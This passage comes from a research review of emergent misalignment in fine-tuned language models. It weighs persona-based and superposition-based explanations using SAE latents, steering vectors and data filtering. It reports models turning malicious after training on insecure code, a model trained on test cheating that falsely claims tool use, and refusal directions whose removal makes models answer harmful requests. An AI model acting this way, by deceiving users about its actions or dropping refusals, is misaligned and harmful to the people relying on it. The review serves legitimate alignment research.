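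The models still learned to give bad advice in the subject they were trained on. So a model does not need a malicious persona to learn the narrow behaviour, though adopting one may be the easiest way, as Soligo's work on narrow misalignment also suggests. Even if insecure coding and malice share a concept, a model can learn to write insecure code without strengthening that concept.

But misalignment gradually returned over more epochs of training (passes through the data), even with strong penalties. Of the three explanations Ustaomeroglu and Qu considered, the best supported is that training changed the earlier layers so that they produced misalignment through other directions in the layer containing the blocked latents. Replacing that layer's activations with the original model's eliminated the misalignment, and a new search found more latents that could control it. Blocking both sets kept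 misalignment lower. It is less likely that the latents changed their meaning during training, because the SAE continued to reconstruct the activations well. Misalignment also returned when the later layers were frozen, which is evidence against the explanation that those layers learned to get around the block.

The return of misalignment is hard to explain by simple overloading. If malice had risen only because its direction happened to overlap with the one for bad advice, blocking that overlap should have stopped it from rising. Instead, training increased malice by another route, as if malice were useful for the task. The return is also evidence against the idea that 20 latents captured the whole concept.

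Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, chose the directions before any fine-tuning. Nadaf ran the same answers through Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct twice, once with an instruction describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and once with an instruction describing the speaker as careful. Because only the instruction changed, the difference in activations reflected how the model represented the speaker. Nadaf repeated this for four subject areas and found that the resulting directions overlapped heavily.

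Removing these directions throughout fine-tuning reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to 0.0%, while removing the same number of random directions changed nothing. Adding these directions to the original model produced misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time. But removing them also stopped the model from learning the narrow behaviour of giving bad advice, which makes the lack of broad misalignment less surprising. BLOCK-EM is therefore the better test on this point.

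Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, found a persona direction in Qwen2.5-32B that has a causal effect on misalignment. Whether fine-tuning used this direction depended on the training method.

### One persona or several

The ten latents in GPT-4o represent more than one concept. Their directions are distinct, though more similar to one another than those of random latents. Steering with the toxic persona latent makes the model recommend more illegal actions without making it less accurate, while steering with a latent for sarcasm and satire makes it less accurate. Models fine-tuned on subtly wrong advice activate a latent for understatement, while those fine-tuned on obviously wrong advice activate latents for sarcasm and give more absurd answers. No single latent reproduces the full pattern of bad behaviour in any fine-tuned model.

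Deception seems to depend partly on a different feature from the toxic persona. Wang and colleagues trained GPT-4o on examples of cheating in programming tests. Its answers became more likely to include false claims that it had used tools it didn't have, although it scored 0% on the main measure of misalignment. Steering the original model with the toxic persona latent did not increase these false claims, but steering it with a latent for characters who deceive each other did.

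A small group of related concepts therefore fits the evidence better than a single malicious persona. This is still a shared-concept explanation, because each latent affects several behaviours and the same latents become more active after training on very different subjects. But if several concepts are involved, some pairs of bad traits should move together much more than others.

The way researchers chose the latents also makes the evidence look stronger than it is. Wang and colleagues tested 1,000 latents and reported the ten with the largest steering effects, so those ten are weak evidence about the typical latent whose activation rises after fine-tuning. They were also chosen for producing villainous answers, so it is unsurprising that they turned out to be about villains. The later studies partly address these problems. BLOCK-EM tested its latents on new prompts and subjects, and Nadaf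 did not use steering to choose directions.

The toxic persona latent could also be a product of hedging, with the SAE blending separate features for violence, contempt and lawlessness because they often occur together in fiction. Hedging can't explain why the traits move together, since they do so in fine-tuned models even when no SAE is involved, but it could make several variables look like one.

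The evidence is stronger against accidental overlap than against overlap that reflects what occurs together in text. Some researchers attribute emergent misalignment to superposition, and testing that explanation requires measuring the feature directions themselves.

### A failure to keep characters apart

In *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, Davi Costa and Renato Vicente offer a different reading of the persona latents. They propose that fine-tuning both moves the assistant towards a darker character and damages the model's ability to represent characters and keep them distinct, so that ideas such as "assistant", "helpful" and "harmful" become mixed. In the usual account, only the first effect occurs and the model keeps its whole range of characters. The mixing resembles overloading, but its cause is the training data, not a lack of room.

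In one study, models played 100 characters, such as a tour guide who specialises in Himalayan flora, and answered a questionnaire about moral values on a scale from 0 to 5. Each character answered every question ten times. After training on insecure code, GPT-4o chose 0 or 5 for 73% of its answers, compared with 19% before training and 48% after training on secure code. A measure of how consistent the repeated answers were also fell by an average of 75% across four models. It fell by 60% after training on secure code, so most of the loss is not specific to bad data.

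The models had not become worse at everything. None scored clearly worse on a test of general knowledge, and GPT-4o still looked up numbers in a table perfectly when the task used the same answer format.

Costa and Vicente also looked inside Qwen3-235B. They recorded its activations for 1,000 characters and calculated the participation ratio,

$$\frac{\left(\sum_i \lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2},$$

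where $\lambda_i$ is the variance along each principal direction. If the characters vary equally along $k$ directions and not at all along the rest, the ratio is $k$. Moving every character the same distance towards a villain would leave it unchanged. In the final layer, it was 10.5% lower after training on insecure code, about 7 percentage points more than the drop after secure code. Averaged over all 94 layers, however, the difference between the two was only about half a point, and there was only one training run of each kind.

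The questionnaire results are another reason to doubt a simple change of character. When the original models played toxic characters, they rated care and fairness low. Most of the insecure-code models, answering as themselves, rated nearly everything high, which none of the toxic characters in the test would have done.

Costa and Vicente accept that both changes could happen together, and note that the toxic persona latent could reflect either. The steering results are easier to explain if the latent represents a character, because steering with it produces a recognisable villain even in the original GPT-4o, whose other personas are intact. A general loss of distinctions also doesn't explain why the answers become malicious rather than just erratic. But it might explain why no single latent matches the behaviour of a fine-tuned model.

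A proposed experiment could distinguish between the two accounts. Researchers would fine-tune a model on harmful data while also training it to keep its original questionnaire answers for each character. If the assistant still became malicious while the other characters remained distinct and consistent, emergent misalignment would not require the characters to collapse.

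## Measuring how close feature directions lie

If emergent misalignment comes from overlapping directions, the direction for insecure code should lie unusually close to those for harmful behaviour, and the models where it lies closest should become the most misaligned. Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2026) tested both predictions in five open models in *Understanding Emergent Misalignment via Feature Superposition Geometry*, and their results are the main evidence for overlap. The first prediction held in every model, but support for the second is much weaker.

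### Gradient spillover

Their argument starts with a short derivation. The activations at a given layer are $h \approx \sum_i f_i d_i$, where each feature direction $d_i$ has length 1 and $f_i$ is the strength of feature $i$. Training on insecure code favours activations that contain more of the insecure-code feature, so suppose it moves them by an amount $\alpha$ along that direction:

$$\Delta h \approx \alpha\, d_{\text{insecure}}.$$

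The reading of another feature $j$ then changes by

$$\Delta f_j \approx \alpha\,(d_j \cdot d_{\text{insecure}}).$$

For directions of length 1, the dot product is the cosine similarity, so the change is proportional to the cosine. Minegishi and colleagues call this effect gradient spillover.

The derivation assumes that one SAE dictionary describes the model both before and after fine-tuning. That seems reasonable, since the SAE that Ustaomeroglu and Qu used still reconstructed the activations well late in training. The derivation also assumes that the SAE reads and writes each feature along the same direction, which is less safe because most SAEs learn the two directions separately. If the encoder reads feature $j$ along $e_j$, the change is $\alpha\,(e_j \cdot d_{\text{insecure}})$, which can be very different from the derived value. For example, when a specific latent has fully absorbed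 a general one, their decoder directions have a cosine of 0.71, but pushing the activations along the specific latent's direction doesn't change the general latent's reading.

The formula also ignores negative biases, which a network can use to filter out small leaks. However, *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) explains that this protection fails if many small pushes add up.

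Spillover could also be larger than the formula predicts, because the formula describes a single small step. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (Springer, Lee and colleagues, 2026) shows that even when updates to a model's weights start out perpendicular to the directions that matter for safety, the curvature of the fine-tuning loss can bend the path of training toward those directions. Under the paper's conditions, the damage to alignment grows with the fourth power of training time. Two features could therefore affect each other even if their cosine was zero before training.

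An experiment by Nadaf also suggests that fine-tuning causes misalignment less directly than the formula implies. Removing the persona directions from the activations during training had prevented misalignment. But when Nadaf only stopped the weights that write to the residual stream from changing along those directions, 26.6% of answers were misaligned, compared with 26.7% without the restriction. Fine-tuning can apparently make a model malicious without changing these weights along the persona directions.

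### Which latents they compared

Minegishi and colleagues used public SAEs for Llama-3.1 8B, OpenAI's gpt-oss 20B and three sizes of Gemma-2. To find latents for insecure code, they showed each model samples of secure and insecure code, each followed by a request to classify it as secure or insecure. They kept the 100 latents whose activations at the last token correlated best with the "insecure" label, and found 100 for secure code in the same way. For toxicity, they compared texts with very high and very low toxicity scores from a public dataset.

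They then took each code latent's highest cosine with any toxic latent and averaged the results. The average was 0.139 to 0.303 for insecure code and 0.044 to 0.076 for secure code. In spaces of this size, a random direction's highest cosine with 100 others would be about 0.04 to 0.05. The secure-code latents in most of the models are therefore about as close to the toxic ones as random directions would be, while the insecure-code latents are several times closer. In Gemma-2 2B, latents for bad health, career and legal advice scored 0.25 to 0.28, compared with about 0.05 for good advice. The gap also appeared in nearly every layer and was largest in the early ones.

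It is less clear what these latents represent. The toxic ones mostly make the model more likely to write swear words or "stupid", unlike the toxic persona latent in GPT-4o, which responds to morally questionable characters. A model can give harmful advice, such as a recipe for antifreeze muffins, without swearing. The insecure-code latents respond to file paths, user permissions and even scientific measurements. The permissions make sense, because the secure and insecure examples differ mainly in who may read or change a file. But the cosines then measure how close file handling is to swearing, which may differ from how close insecure coding is to malice.

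Very different arrangements can also produce the same average. Suppose 16 of the 100 latents were on both lists. Each would have a cosine of 1 with itself, so the average would be about 0.2 even if the other 84 were no closer than chance. That would look more like a shared concept than like separate features that overlap.

### Closeness and misalignment across models

To measure misalignment, Minegishi and colleagues asked each model eight open questions many times and had GPT-4o grade the answers. None of the original models gave a misaligned answer. The table shows the counts after fine-tuning.

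| Model | Insecure-to-toxic similarity | Misaligned answers after insecure code | Secure-to-toxic similarity | Misaligned answers after secure code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 2B | 0.209 | 97 | 0.047 | 56 |
| Gemma-2 9B | 0.173 | 63 | 0.044 | 16 |
| Gemma-2 27B | 0.139 | 6 | 0.051 | 0 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 0.303 | 35 | 0.045 | 11 |
| gpt-oss 20B | 0.168 | 81 | 0.076 | 11 |

Similarity and misalignment rise and fall together across the three Gemma models, with a correlation of 0.99, but the correlation across all five models is 0.03. Llama has by far the highest similarity but only 35 misaligned answers, while gpt-oss has 81 at a similarity slightly below that of Gemma-2 9B. Five models are too few to establish a relationship or rule one out, and the Gemma correlation is harder to interpret because those models also differ in size.

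The results for secure code are a bigger problem. Secure code did not cause misalignment in GPT-4o, but in Gemma-2 2B it caused 56 misaligned answers, even though its latents were no closer to the toxic ones than expected by chance. Subtracting the secure-code counts leaves 41, 47 and 6 misaligned answers for the three Gemma models, so the 9B model now has more than the 2B model despite its lower similarity. Some of the misalignment must have another cause. It may be forgetting, in which any narrow fine-tuning removes some of a model's earlier safety training.

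Bad advice also reverses the order of the two smaller Gemma models. The 9B model gave more misaligned answers than the 2B model after bad health advice (546 to 297), bad career advice (503 to 419) and bad legal advice (538 to 347). The 27B model never gave more than 28. Closeness could explain this reversal only if the advice latents, unlike the code latents, were closer to the toxic latents in the 9B model than in the 2B model.

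Models may also differ in how much they learn from the same data. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that misalignment usually increased as the training loss fell. Minegishi and colleagues trained every model for one pass through the data, so the 27B model's counts might be low partly because it changed less. It would be fairer to compare the models at points where they had learned the bad behaviour equally well.

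Zhang and colleagues have better evidence that geometry before fine-tuning matters, although they studied the geometry of prompts, not traits. They measured how much the activations for each test question overlapped with those for the training questions. The greater the overlap, the more the test question's shift after fine-tuning tended to resemble that of the training questions. The activations before fine-tuning also predicted 20% to 50% of the variance in later alignment scores. But any learned change should spread more easily between similar questions, whether it is a leak between features or a new persona.

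Nadaf measured overlap in the weights instead, as the cosine between the first step of fine-tuning and the direction of weight change that would make misaligned answers to unrelated questions more likely. The cosine was 0.019 for insecure code and 0.023 for ordinary, harmless chat, compared with about 0.000003 for a random direction. If overlap at the start of training determined the outcome, training on harmless chat should be at least as dangerous as training on insecure code.

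Minegishi and colleagues also tracked Gemma-2 2B during training. On the test questions, its activations moved toward both the insecure-code and the toxic latents as misaligned answers became more common. Spillover predicts this shift, but so does a change of persona, since a model about to give a malicious answer should activate toxic latents whatever the reason.

### Filtering the training data

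If closeness to toxic latents causes misalignment, removing the closest training examples should reduce it. Minegishi and colleagues mixed secure and insecure code, removed the half of the examples nearest to the toxic latents, and trained Gemma-2 2B on the rest. Misaligned answers fell from 87 to 57, while removing a random half reduced them only to 84. In the 9B model, they fell from 62 to 27 when the nearest half was removed and to 53 when a random half was removed.

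A filter that used a language model as a judge did almost as well in the 2B model, with 59 misaligned answers. The comparison was unfair because the judge had instructions to look for violence, sexual content and criminal planning, and to ignore code that was merely buggy. A judge that looked for security holes might have done better than the geometric filter.

The geometric filter might work mainly by removing insecure code, since its result of 57 is nearly the same as the 56 that secure code alone produced. The models' perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, is some evidence against this. On insecure code, perplexity was 1.760 after geometric filtering and 1.766 after random removal. If geometric filtering had removed most of the insecure examples, perplexity should have been higher than after random removal, which removed only half of them. But the difference is tiny,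 and secure and insecure code look so alike that perplexity may not be a sensitive test.

Even a perfect result would not have shown that the distance between two features matters. The filter ranks examples by the cosine between their activations and the toxic directions, then removes those with the highest values. On the persona account, these could be the examples that most suggest a malicious author, so removing them should help whether or not the distance between features matters.

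### Meaning as a source of overlap

Minegishi and colleagues suggest that the directions are close because training places features that occur together side by side, and people often discuss insecure practices, such as letting anyone change a file, in informal forums where they also swear. Overlap also mirrored co-occurrence in the bag-of-words networks of Prieto and colleagues, where it made the readings more accurate. Minegishi and colleagues' account is therefore closer to the shared-concept explanation than its emphasis on superposition suggests. Even if the network had more room, the two features might still lie close together because they appear in the same kinds of text.

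Under the definition that Shi and colleagues adopt, features are in superposition only if their directions overlap and a decoder can recover each feature separately. A cosine of 0.2 between two feature directions therefore does not show superposition on its own.

Kozlowski, Dai and Boutyline (2025), in *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings*, provide more direct evidence that meaning determines many of these angles. They studied the vectors a model assigns to words before its first layer. For each of 28 scales, such as kind–cruel and foolish–wise, they took ten pairs of opposites, subtracted one word's vector from the other's in each pair, and averaged the differences. They also had ratings of 301 words on the same scales from a survey of 1,750 Americans.

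In Gemma-3 12B, the directions for many pairs of scales were nearly perpendicular, but many others had cosines between 0.1 and 0.3. Scales that people used in similar ways tended to have similar directions, with a correlation of 0.76 between the cosines and the survey. Three underlying dimensions accounted for 40% to 55% of the variation across all 28 scales, and the most important ran from good to bad.

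Kozlowski and colleagues then changed the word vectors to test whether the overlap affected the model's answers. Moving "winter" toward "beautiful", for example, also made the model more likely to call winter kind. Across pairs of scales, this side effect grew with the cosine between their directions, reaching about 10 percentage points for the closest pairs in the smallest model. This supports the proportional rule behind gradient spillover better than the comparison across five models does, because the researchers moved the vectors themselves. But the overlap here reflects meaning, and geometry alone can't show whether two scales also depend on a shared variable.

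Insecure code and toxicity may lie close together simply because both fall on the bad side of the good–bad dimension. "Insecure", "incorrect" and "toxic" are all negative labels, and Minegishi and colleagues found the insecure-code latents by prompting the model for a verdict, so some of those latents may represent a bad verdict of any kind. A useful control would be to repeat the measurement with a negative label that has little to do with malice, such as "ungrammatical". If latents for bad grammar were just as close to the toxic ones, but training on bad grammar did not make models malicious, closeness would be a poor guide to misalignment.

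Related features can also lie far apart. Shi and colleagues describe a study of Llama-3.1 8B in which decoder cosines did not separate the groups of latents for colours, days and temperature, but co-activation patterns did. A low cosine between two traits is therefore weak evidence that the traits are unrelated.

### The missing experiment

Minegishi and colleagues call their analysis primarily correlational. They propose changing the distance between features directly and checking whether misalignment follows. Ustaomeroglu and Qu instead blocked latents during training, which limits how active the features become but doesn't set the angle between them.

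Moving features apart in a finished model could damage the model. Kozlowski and colleagues tried whitening, which evens out the word vectors so that their main directions no longer correlate. Others had used whitening to reduce side effects, but it lowered the match with human ratings by about 20%. If a similar change to a whole model prevented misalignment, the cause might be the loss of meaning rather than the extra distance between features. Changing the text a model learns from may be a better way to move its features.

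Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) ran something close to the first half of such an experiment in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*. They trained a tiny transformer to store 12 features in a four-dimensional residual stream and varied the amount of data for some of them. Those features overlapped heavily with others when they had little data, but the overlap fell sharply toward the average for the remaining features as the data increased.

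Li and colleagues then pre-trained a series of one-billion-parameter language models on the same clean text plus increasing amounts of text from 4chan, an anonymous forum with a lot of abuse, up to 25% of the total. The models became more toxic, but probes could detect toxicity more accurately, and steering could remove it with less damage to other abilities. They did not fine-tune these models on insecure code to test for emergent misalignment.

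Fine-tuning them that way would be informative because the two explanations might make conflicting predictions. If extra toxic text separates toxicity from unrelated features, the overloading explanation predicts less misalignment. The shared-concept explanation predicts at least as much, because the model would have a clearer idea of a nasty character to adopt. Researchers would also have to measure the angles, since extra forum text that discussed code might bring the two features closer together.

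*Alignment Pretraining* (2026) compares emergent misalignment in models whose pre-training text differed in what it said about AI, including one trained on extra text about well-behaved AI. All four main models became misaligned after fine-tuning on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or extreme sports, and none consistently did better than the others. But text about AI may have little effect on the distance between the feature directions for bad advice and malice, so this is only a weak test of the geometric account.

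The closest to a complete experiment uses an artificial language. In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) trained a small transformer from scratch on sequences they generated. Each prompt belonged to a domain, which determined the items that could appear and their order, and to a task, which determined the items to repeat in the answer. Every task had two valid answers, such as the last item or the first, and the researchers treated one of them as misaligned. They trained the model to give the aligned answer everywhere, then fine-tuned it to give the misaligned answer for one task in one domain and measured how far that behavior spread.

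It spread more to similar domains and tasks, and the task mattered more. Changing the task sharply reduced the spread even when the domains were similar. Askin and colleagues found the same pattern when they fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B on harmful answers in ordinary language. Their tasks included giving advice and summarising, and their domains were medicine, finance and sport.

In the artificial language, misalignment also spread more widely from tasks that the model had learned well. This is weak evidence against crowding. In the tiny network of Li and colleagues, the features with the least data overlapped most, so if crowding caused the spread, misalignment should spread more widely from poorly learned tasks. But the artificial-language comparison covers only six tasks, and a model that has barely learned a task may have little misalignment to spread.

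Askin and colleagues controlled how similar the tasks were but did not directly control the distance between their directions. Similarity and distance probably change together, but the same setup could separate them. A researcher could keep the tasks the same, vary the width of the residual stream, and confirm that the directions had moved closer together or further apart. After training each model until it had learned the second answer equally well, the researcher could measure the spread again. If the spread increased as the directions moved closer, their overlap would be a likely cause. If it depended only on how similar the tasks were, the model would probably be using a common computation for them.

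## Steering one trait and watching the others

Fine-tuning changes many weights at once, so when several traits move together, it is hard to tell which change moved which trait. Steering doesn't change the weights, so it is easier to see how changing one trait affects the others. If two traits depend on the same internal variable, changing that variable should move both, but if they are separate, there should be some way to move one without the other.

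### How researchers build a persona vector

A persona vector is a trait direction for a character trait, such as evil, sycophancy or a tendency to hallucinate (to state invented facts). To get contrasting answers, researchers often instruct the model to show the trait or to avoid it. If $h_i^{+}$ are the activations at one layer for the $n_+$ answers that show the trait, and $h_j^{-}$ are those for the $n_-$ answers that don't, the vector is the difference between the averages:

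$$w = \frac{1}{n_+}\sum_i h_i^{+} - \frac{1}{n_-}\sum_j h_j^{-}.$$

*Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues, 2025) uses this formula and credits *Persona Vectors* (Runjin Chen and colleagues, 2025) with automating the method.

Such a vector can also contain incidental features, so some side effects come from the vector rather than the trait. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) measured this for refusal, the tendency to decline harmful requests. Removing the standard refusal vector from Gemma 2 2B lowered its score on TruthfulQA, the test of common misconceptions, from 55.8 to 47.8. They then used gradient descent to search for a direction that controls refusal but leaves answers to harmless requests unchanged. Removing that direction instead lowered the score only to 51.4. Across seven models, directions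 found this way reduced the drop by 40% on average, so much of the apparent link between refusal and truthfulness came from how researchers had built the vector.

### Side effects across many behaviours

The most detailed map of side effects is in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (Ong, Sim and colleagues, 2026). The researchers steered each of three open models with vectors for about 50 behaviours, such as thoroughness and initiative. A separate language model scored the answers on 67 behaviours, most of them on a scale from 1 to 4. For each pair of behaviours, they measured how the score for one changed as they steered harder towards the other.

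Between 33% and 50% of the pairs showed a significant side effect, typically of 0.20 to 0.25 points. In a small control, random vectors changed the scores by only about 0.007 points, even at 7.5 times the usual strength. So the side effects depend on which vector the researchers add, not just on adding one.

A single pattern accounted for about 64% of the variation in these effects. At one end, the model explains more, gives more examples and takes more initiative, and at the other it is terse. This shared factor is much more mundane than a persona, and many of the vectors may simply contain some talkativeness along with the intended behaviour. But talkativeness doesn't explain all the effects, because about half of the significant ones hardly changed when the researchers removed the pattern, and answer length explained at most 19% of them.

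The angle between two trait vectors poorly predicted how steering one trait would affect the other. Cosine similarity explained at most 19% of the variation in these side effects, and the best of several adjusted versions explained 23%. One reason is that the side effect often depends on which of the two traits is steered. Among pairs with significant effects both ways, 18% to 26% had effects with opposite signs. In Gemma 3 4B, for example, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, but steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough.

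Simple overlap can't produce this result, because $u \cdot v$ equals $v \cdot u$, and neither can a single shared variable that raises both behaviours. Perhaps the effect depends on the text the model writes. A thorough answer has room for caveats, while a model that keeps expressing doubt may cut its answer short. A researcher could test this by having the steered model score fixed continuations, so that its own earlier words can't influence the result.

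*SteeringSafety* (Siu, Crispino and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark that covers traits closer to those that worry safety researchers. It uses five steering methods to suppress refusal, reduce hallucination or reduce bias, then tests the models on 18 datasets. Social behaviours such as sycophancy were the most vulnerable, worsening by up to 76%, while reasoning changed by less than 2% on average. Reducing one kind of hallucination moved Gemma-2-2B's political answers to the left and Llama-3.1-8B's to the right.

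Accidental overlap predicts opposite shifts like these, and Siu and colleagues suggest superposition as the cause, but only as a hypothesis. The two models were also trained on different data, which could have given them different associations. Side effects varied with the method even within one model. In Llama, two methods reduced unsupported claims, but one also reduced contradictions of a supplied text while the other increased them. Some side effects came from intervening too strongly. When the researchers dropped a filter that rejected interventions with large effects on ordinary answers, side effects often more than doubled.

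### Side effects that come from the judge

A language model that grades answers may show a halo effect, in which its general impression of an answer influences every score it gives. If steering makes a model more pleasant, the grader might also score that model as more conscientious and open-minded, even if neither trait has changed.

Ong and colleagues have the best evidence against a halo effect as the main cause of their results. When the same judge scored unsteered answers, the strongest pattern explained only 8.6% to 10% of the variation, and a general halo should have appeared in those scores too. A second judge from another model family ranked answers much as the first had (correlation 0.93), but two language models could share a bias. When one of the researchers rated answers without seeing the judge's scores, the two sets of ratings agreed closely enough to pass a preset threshold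 on only four of fifteen behaviours.

Researchers could check directly for a halo effect by having the judge score human-written answers that combine the traits in every way, such as kind but careless and cruel but careful. If the judge's scores for the two traits rise together on these texts, the judge will exaggerate any link between the traits in a steered model.

### Why perpendicular directions can affect each other

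If steering along one trait direction still moves a second trait after researchers have made the two directions perpendicular, overlap between them at that layer can't be the cause. But a later layer may connect them. Suppose $u$ and $v$ are perpendicular and a neuron in the next layer reads $u$ and writes $v$, so that the layer adds

$$0.3\,\mathrm{ReLU}(u \cdot h)\,v.$$

If the reading along $u$ starts at zero, a push of 2 along $u$ raises the reading along $v$ by 0.6 one layer later. If the two directions had a cosine of 0.3, the same push would have raised it by 0.6 immediately. A side effect that first appears a layer later therefore counts against simple overlap. The neuron might connect the traits because the model uses one to compute the other, or because the neuron is overloaded with two unrelated jobs, so the side effect isn't yet evidence for a shared concept.

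Wollschläger and colleagues found such a connection in real models. They trained a second refusal direction perpendicular to the standard one, then removed one direction at a time while the model read 128 harmful requests. Removing either direction changed how strongly the other appeared in later layers.

They therefore proposed a stricter condition, representational independence. Let $x^{(l)}$ be the model's activations at layer $l$, and let $x^{(l)}_{-\mu}$ be the activations when the researcher removes direction $\mu$ throughout the network. Directions $\lambda$ and $\mu$ are representationally independent if, at every layer tested,

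$$\cos(x^{(l)},\lambda)=\cos(x^{(l)}_{-\mu},\lambda) \quad\text{and}\quad \cos(x^{(l)},\mu)=\cos(x^{(l)}_{-\lambda},\mu).$$

In other words, removing one direction must not change how closely the activations align with the other, even after later layers have processed them.

The researchers penalised violations of this condition during the search and found several nearly independent directions that each controlled refusal. In Gemma 2 2B, removing more of them together made the model answer more of the harmful requests, and removing four or more worked better than removing the standard direction. So even refusal, which earlier work had traced to a single direction, seems to have several internal causes. The definition is limited, though, because two representationally independent directions can still affect the same behaviour, as these do. Researchers therefore have to measure behaviour too.

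Ong and colleagues forecast side effects by modelling how later layers transform a push. From unsteered text, they learned a matrix $W$ that predicts how activations change over the next four or five layers, and a probe $r_j$ that detects behaviour $j$ after those layers. Their forecast of how steering with $v_i$ affects behaviour $j$ is $r_j \cdot (Wv_i)$. Among the largest effects it predicted, the forecast got the direction right 68% to 78% of the time, compared with 50% to 58% for always guessing the more common direction. This is a clear improvement but leaves much unexplained, mostly because the probes are imperfect.

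### The Big Five after orthogonalisation

In *Do Personality Traits Interfere?*, Bhandari, Naseem and Nasim (2026) tested perpendicular vectors on the Big Five, the personality traits that psychologists most often measure. They steered Llama-3-8B and Ministral-8B up and down on each trait, interviewed the models with a personality questionnaire, and had GPT-4o-mini rate the answers from 1 to 5. They then made all five vectors perpendicular and repeated the test. The table shows Llama's rating when steered up minus its rating when steered down.

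| Trait steered | Change in that trait, original vectors | Largest side effect | Change in that trait, perpendicular vectors | Largest side effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 3.1 | −3.5 (neuroticism) | 2.9 | −3.0 (neuroticism) |
| Conscientiousness | 2.9 | −2.9 (neuroticism) | 2.9 | 2.6 (agreeableness) |
| Extraversion | 3.0 | −3.1 (neuroticism) | 3.0 | −2.5 (neuroticism) |
| Agreeableness | 3.3 | 2.8 (conscientiousness) | 3.7 | −3.1 (neuroticism) |
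| Neuroticism | 3.1 | −3.1 (agreeableness) | 3.2 | −3.1 (agreeableness) |

The side effects barely shrank. Bhandari and colleagues conclude that removing geometric overlap does not make the traits behave independently, which is correct, but this doesn't mean the vectors no longer have anything in common. Take any five perpendicular vectors of length 1, $e_1$ to $e_5$, and the direction of their sum, $c=(e_1+\dots+e_5)/\sqrt5$. Then

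$$e_i \cdot c = \frac{1}{\sqrt5} \approx 0.45$$

for every one of them. If $c$ represents something like general pleasantness, steering with any of the five vectors still makes the model more pleasant. (For neuroticism, which moves the other way, the vector to use is the one for calmness.) Kozlowski and colleagues found that a good–bad dimension accounts for much of the overlap between word scales, so a direction like this is plausible.

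The rating scale may also hide an improvement. The largest possible difference is 4 points, and many of the differences are close to 3, so a side effect could weaken a lot inside the model before the ratings changed. Weaker steering would be a fairer test. A halo effect is also possible, because the study relied on a single judge and socially desirable traits mostly rose together while neuroticism fell. The perpendicular vectors also reduced fluency, which might have affected the ratings.

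Some traits may move together in a model because they do in people. *ActTraitBench* (2026) reports that in human questionnaires, extraversion has a correlation of −0.44 with neuroticism and 0.39 with conscientiousness. A model trained on human writing could learn these associations even without overloaded neurons. However, Llama matches people on only one of these pairs. Steering it towards extraversion with the perpendicular vector lowered neuroticism by 2.5 points, but also slightly lowered conscientiousness.

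Other studies found smaller side effects. In *PERSONA* (2026), steering towards nervousness also raised carelessness, but only 18% as much. *Activation-Space Personality Steering* (2025) found that forcing the Big Five directions to be perpendicular made steering much less effective, and suggests that the traits rely on shared structure that the model needs to write coherently. *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs* (2025) reports that an explicit description of a personality in the prompt overrides the steering vector.

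To test whether several vectors rely on the same thing, researchers should remove everything the others span at once, not one vector at a time. *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (2026) steered how models described their own appetite for risk, using families of vectors from different sources. When one other family was removed at a time, the vectors for risk dispositions kept 72% of their effect on average, and those for Big Five profiles kept 76%. When all the other families were removed together, they kept only 7% and 33%. The one-at-a-time tests alone would have suggested mostly separate causes, even though the families had a large part in common.

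The same study found that the directions that change a model's descriptions of its risk-taking are separate from those that change its actual choices. A questionnaire like the one Bhandari and colleagues used may therefore reveal links between a model's self-descriptions that don't extend to its behavior.

### Training features to be nearly perpendicular

In *Superposition Without Interference?*, Miller, Draye and Schölkopf (2026) changed the model's own features rather than the steering vectors. They placed an SAE in the middle of Gemma 2 2B, so that all the information in the residual stream had to pass through it, and trained it with a penalty on overlap between its decoder directions. They then fine-tuned the model around the SAE on mathematics questions.

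They also derived a limit on how far an intervention can spread. In their simplified model, if the researcher pushes feature $j$ by $\delta$, the part of the limit that comes from the push is proportional to

$$\delta^2 \sum_{k\neq j}(f_j\cdot f_k)^2,$$

where $f_j$ and $f_k$ are feature directions of length 1. Many tiny overlaps can therefore add up. The SAE has 65,536 features and Gemma 2 2B has 2,304 dimensions, so even the best possible arrangement would leave this sum at about 27 on average. The penalty can reduce interference, but it can't eliminate superposition.

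The researchers found twelve features for men's names and swapped one for another while the model solved word problems. A perfect swap would change only the name. The new name appeared in 62.2% of the answers without the penalty and in 74.9% with the strongest penalty, and the model still solved about as many problems. In one test, they replaced the feature for "Mike" with one for words beginning with "aqua", and the model wrote about Aquaman and still got the answer right.

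This is direct evidence that reducing overlap can make an intervention cleaner, but the benefit is uneven. The strongest penalty raised the share of the original wording that remained after a swap from 76.3% to 77.3%. Two weaker penalties lowered it to 74.6% and 73.0%, even though they also made the features more perpendicular. If overlap were the main cause of unwanted changes, even a weak penalty should have helped a little.

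Names are also an easy case, since the answer to a word problem doesn't depend on who is in it. Miller and colleagues tested places and animals too, but not behavioural traits. A more relevant experiment would be to fine-tune the penalised and unpenalised models on insecure code until both had learned it equally well, then compare how malicious they had become.

### Harmfulness without refusal

Steering can separate traits that seem to be one. Jiachen Zhao and colleagues did this with harmfulness and refusal in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025). Researchers had often treated the refusal direction as a measure of harmfulness, because models usually refuse requests that they recognise as harmful.

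The researchers compared activations at two points in the prompt. At the last token of the user's request, the activations clustered by whether the request was harmful. At the end of the prompt, after the markers that close the user's turn, they clustered by whether the model was going to refuse, so a harmful request that the model was about to answer was grouped with the harmless ones. The researchers took one direction from each position.

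Steering along either direction made the model refuse harmless requests, so refusals alone could not distinguish the two directions. Zhao and colleagues therefore added a question to each harmless request, asking whether the request could cause harm, and told the model to answer "No" or "Certainly". Steering along the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while steering along the refusal direction generally left it at "No".

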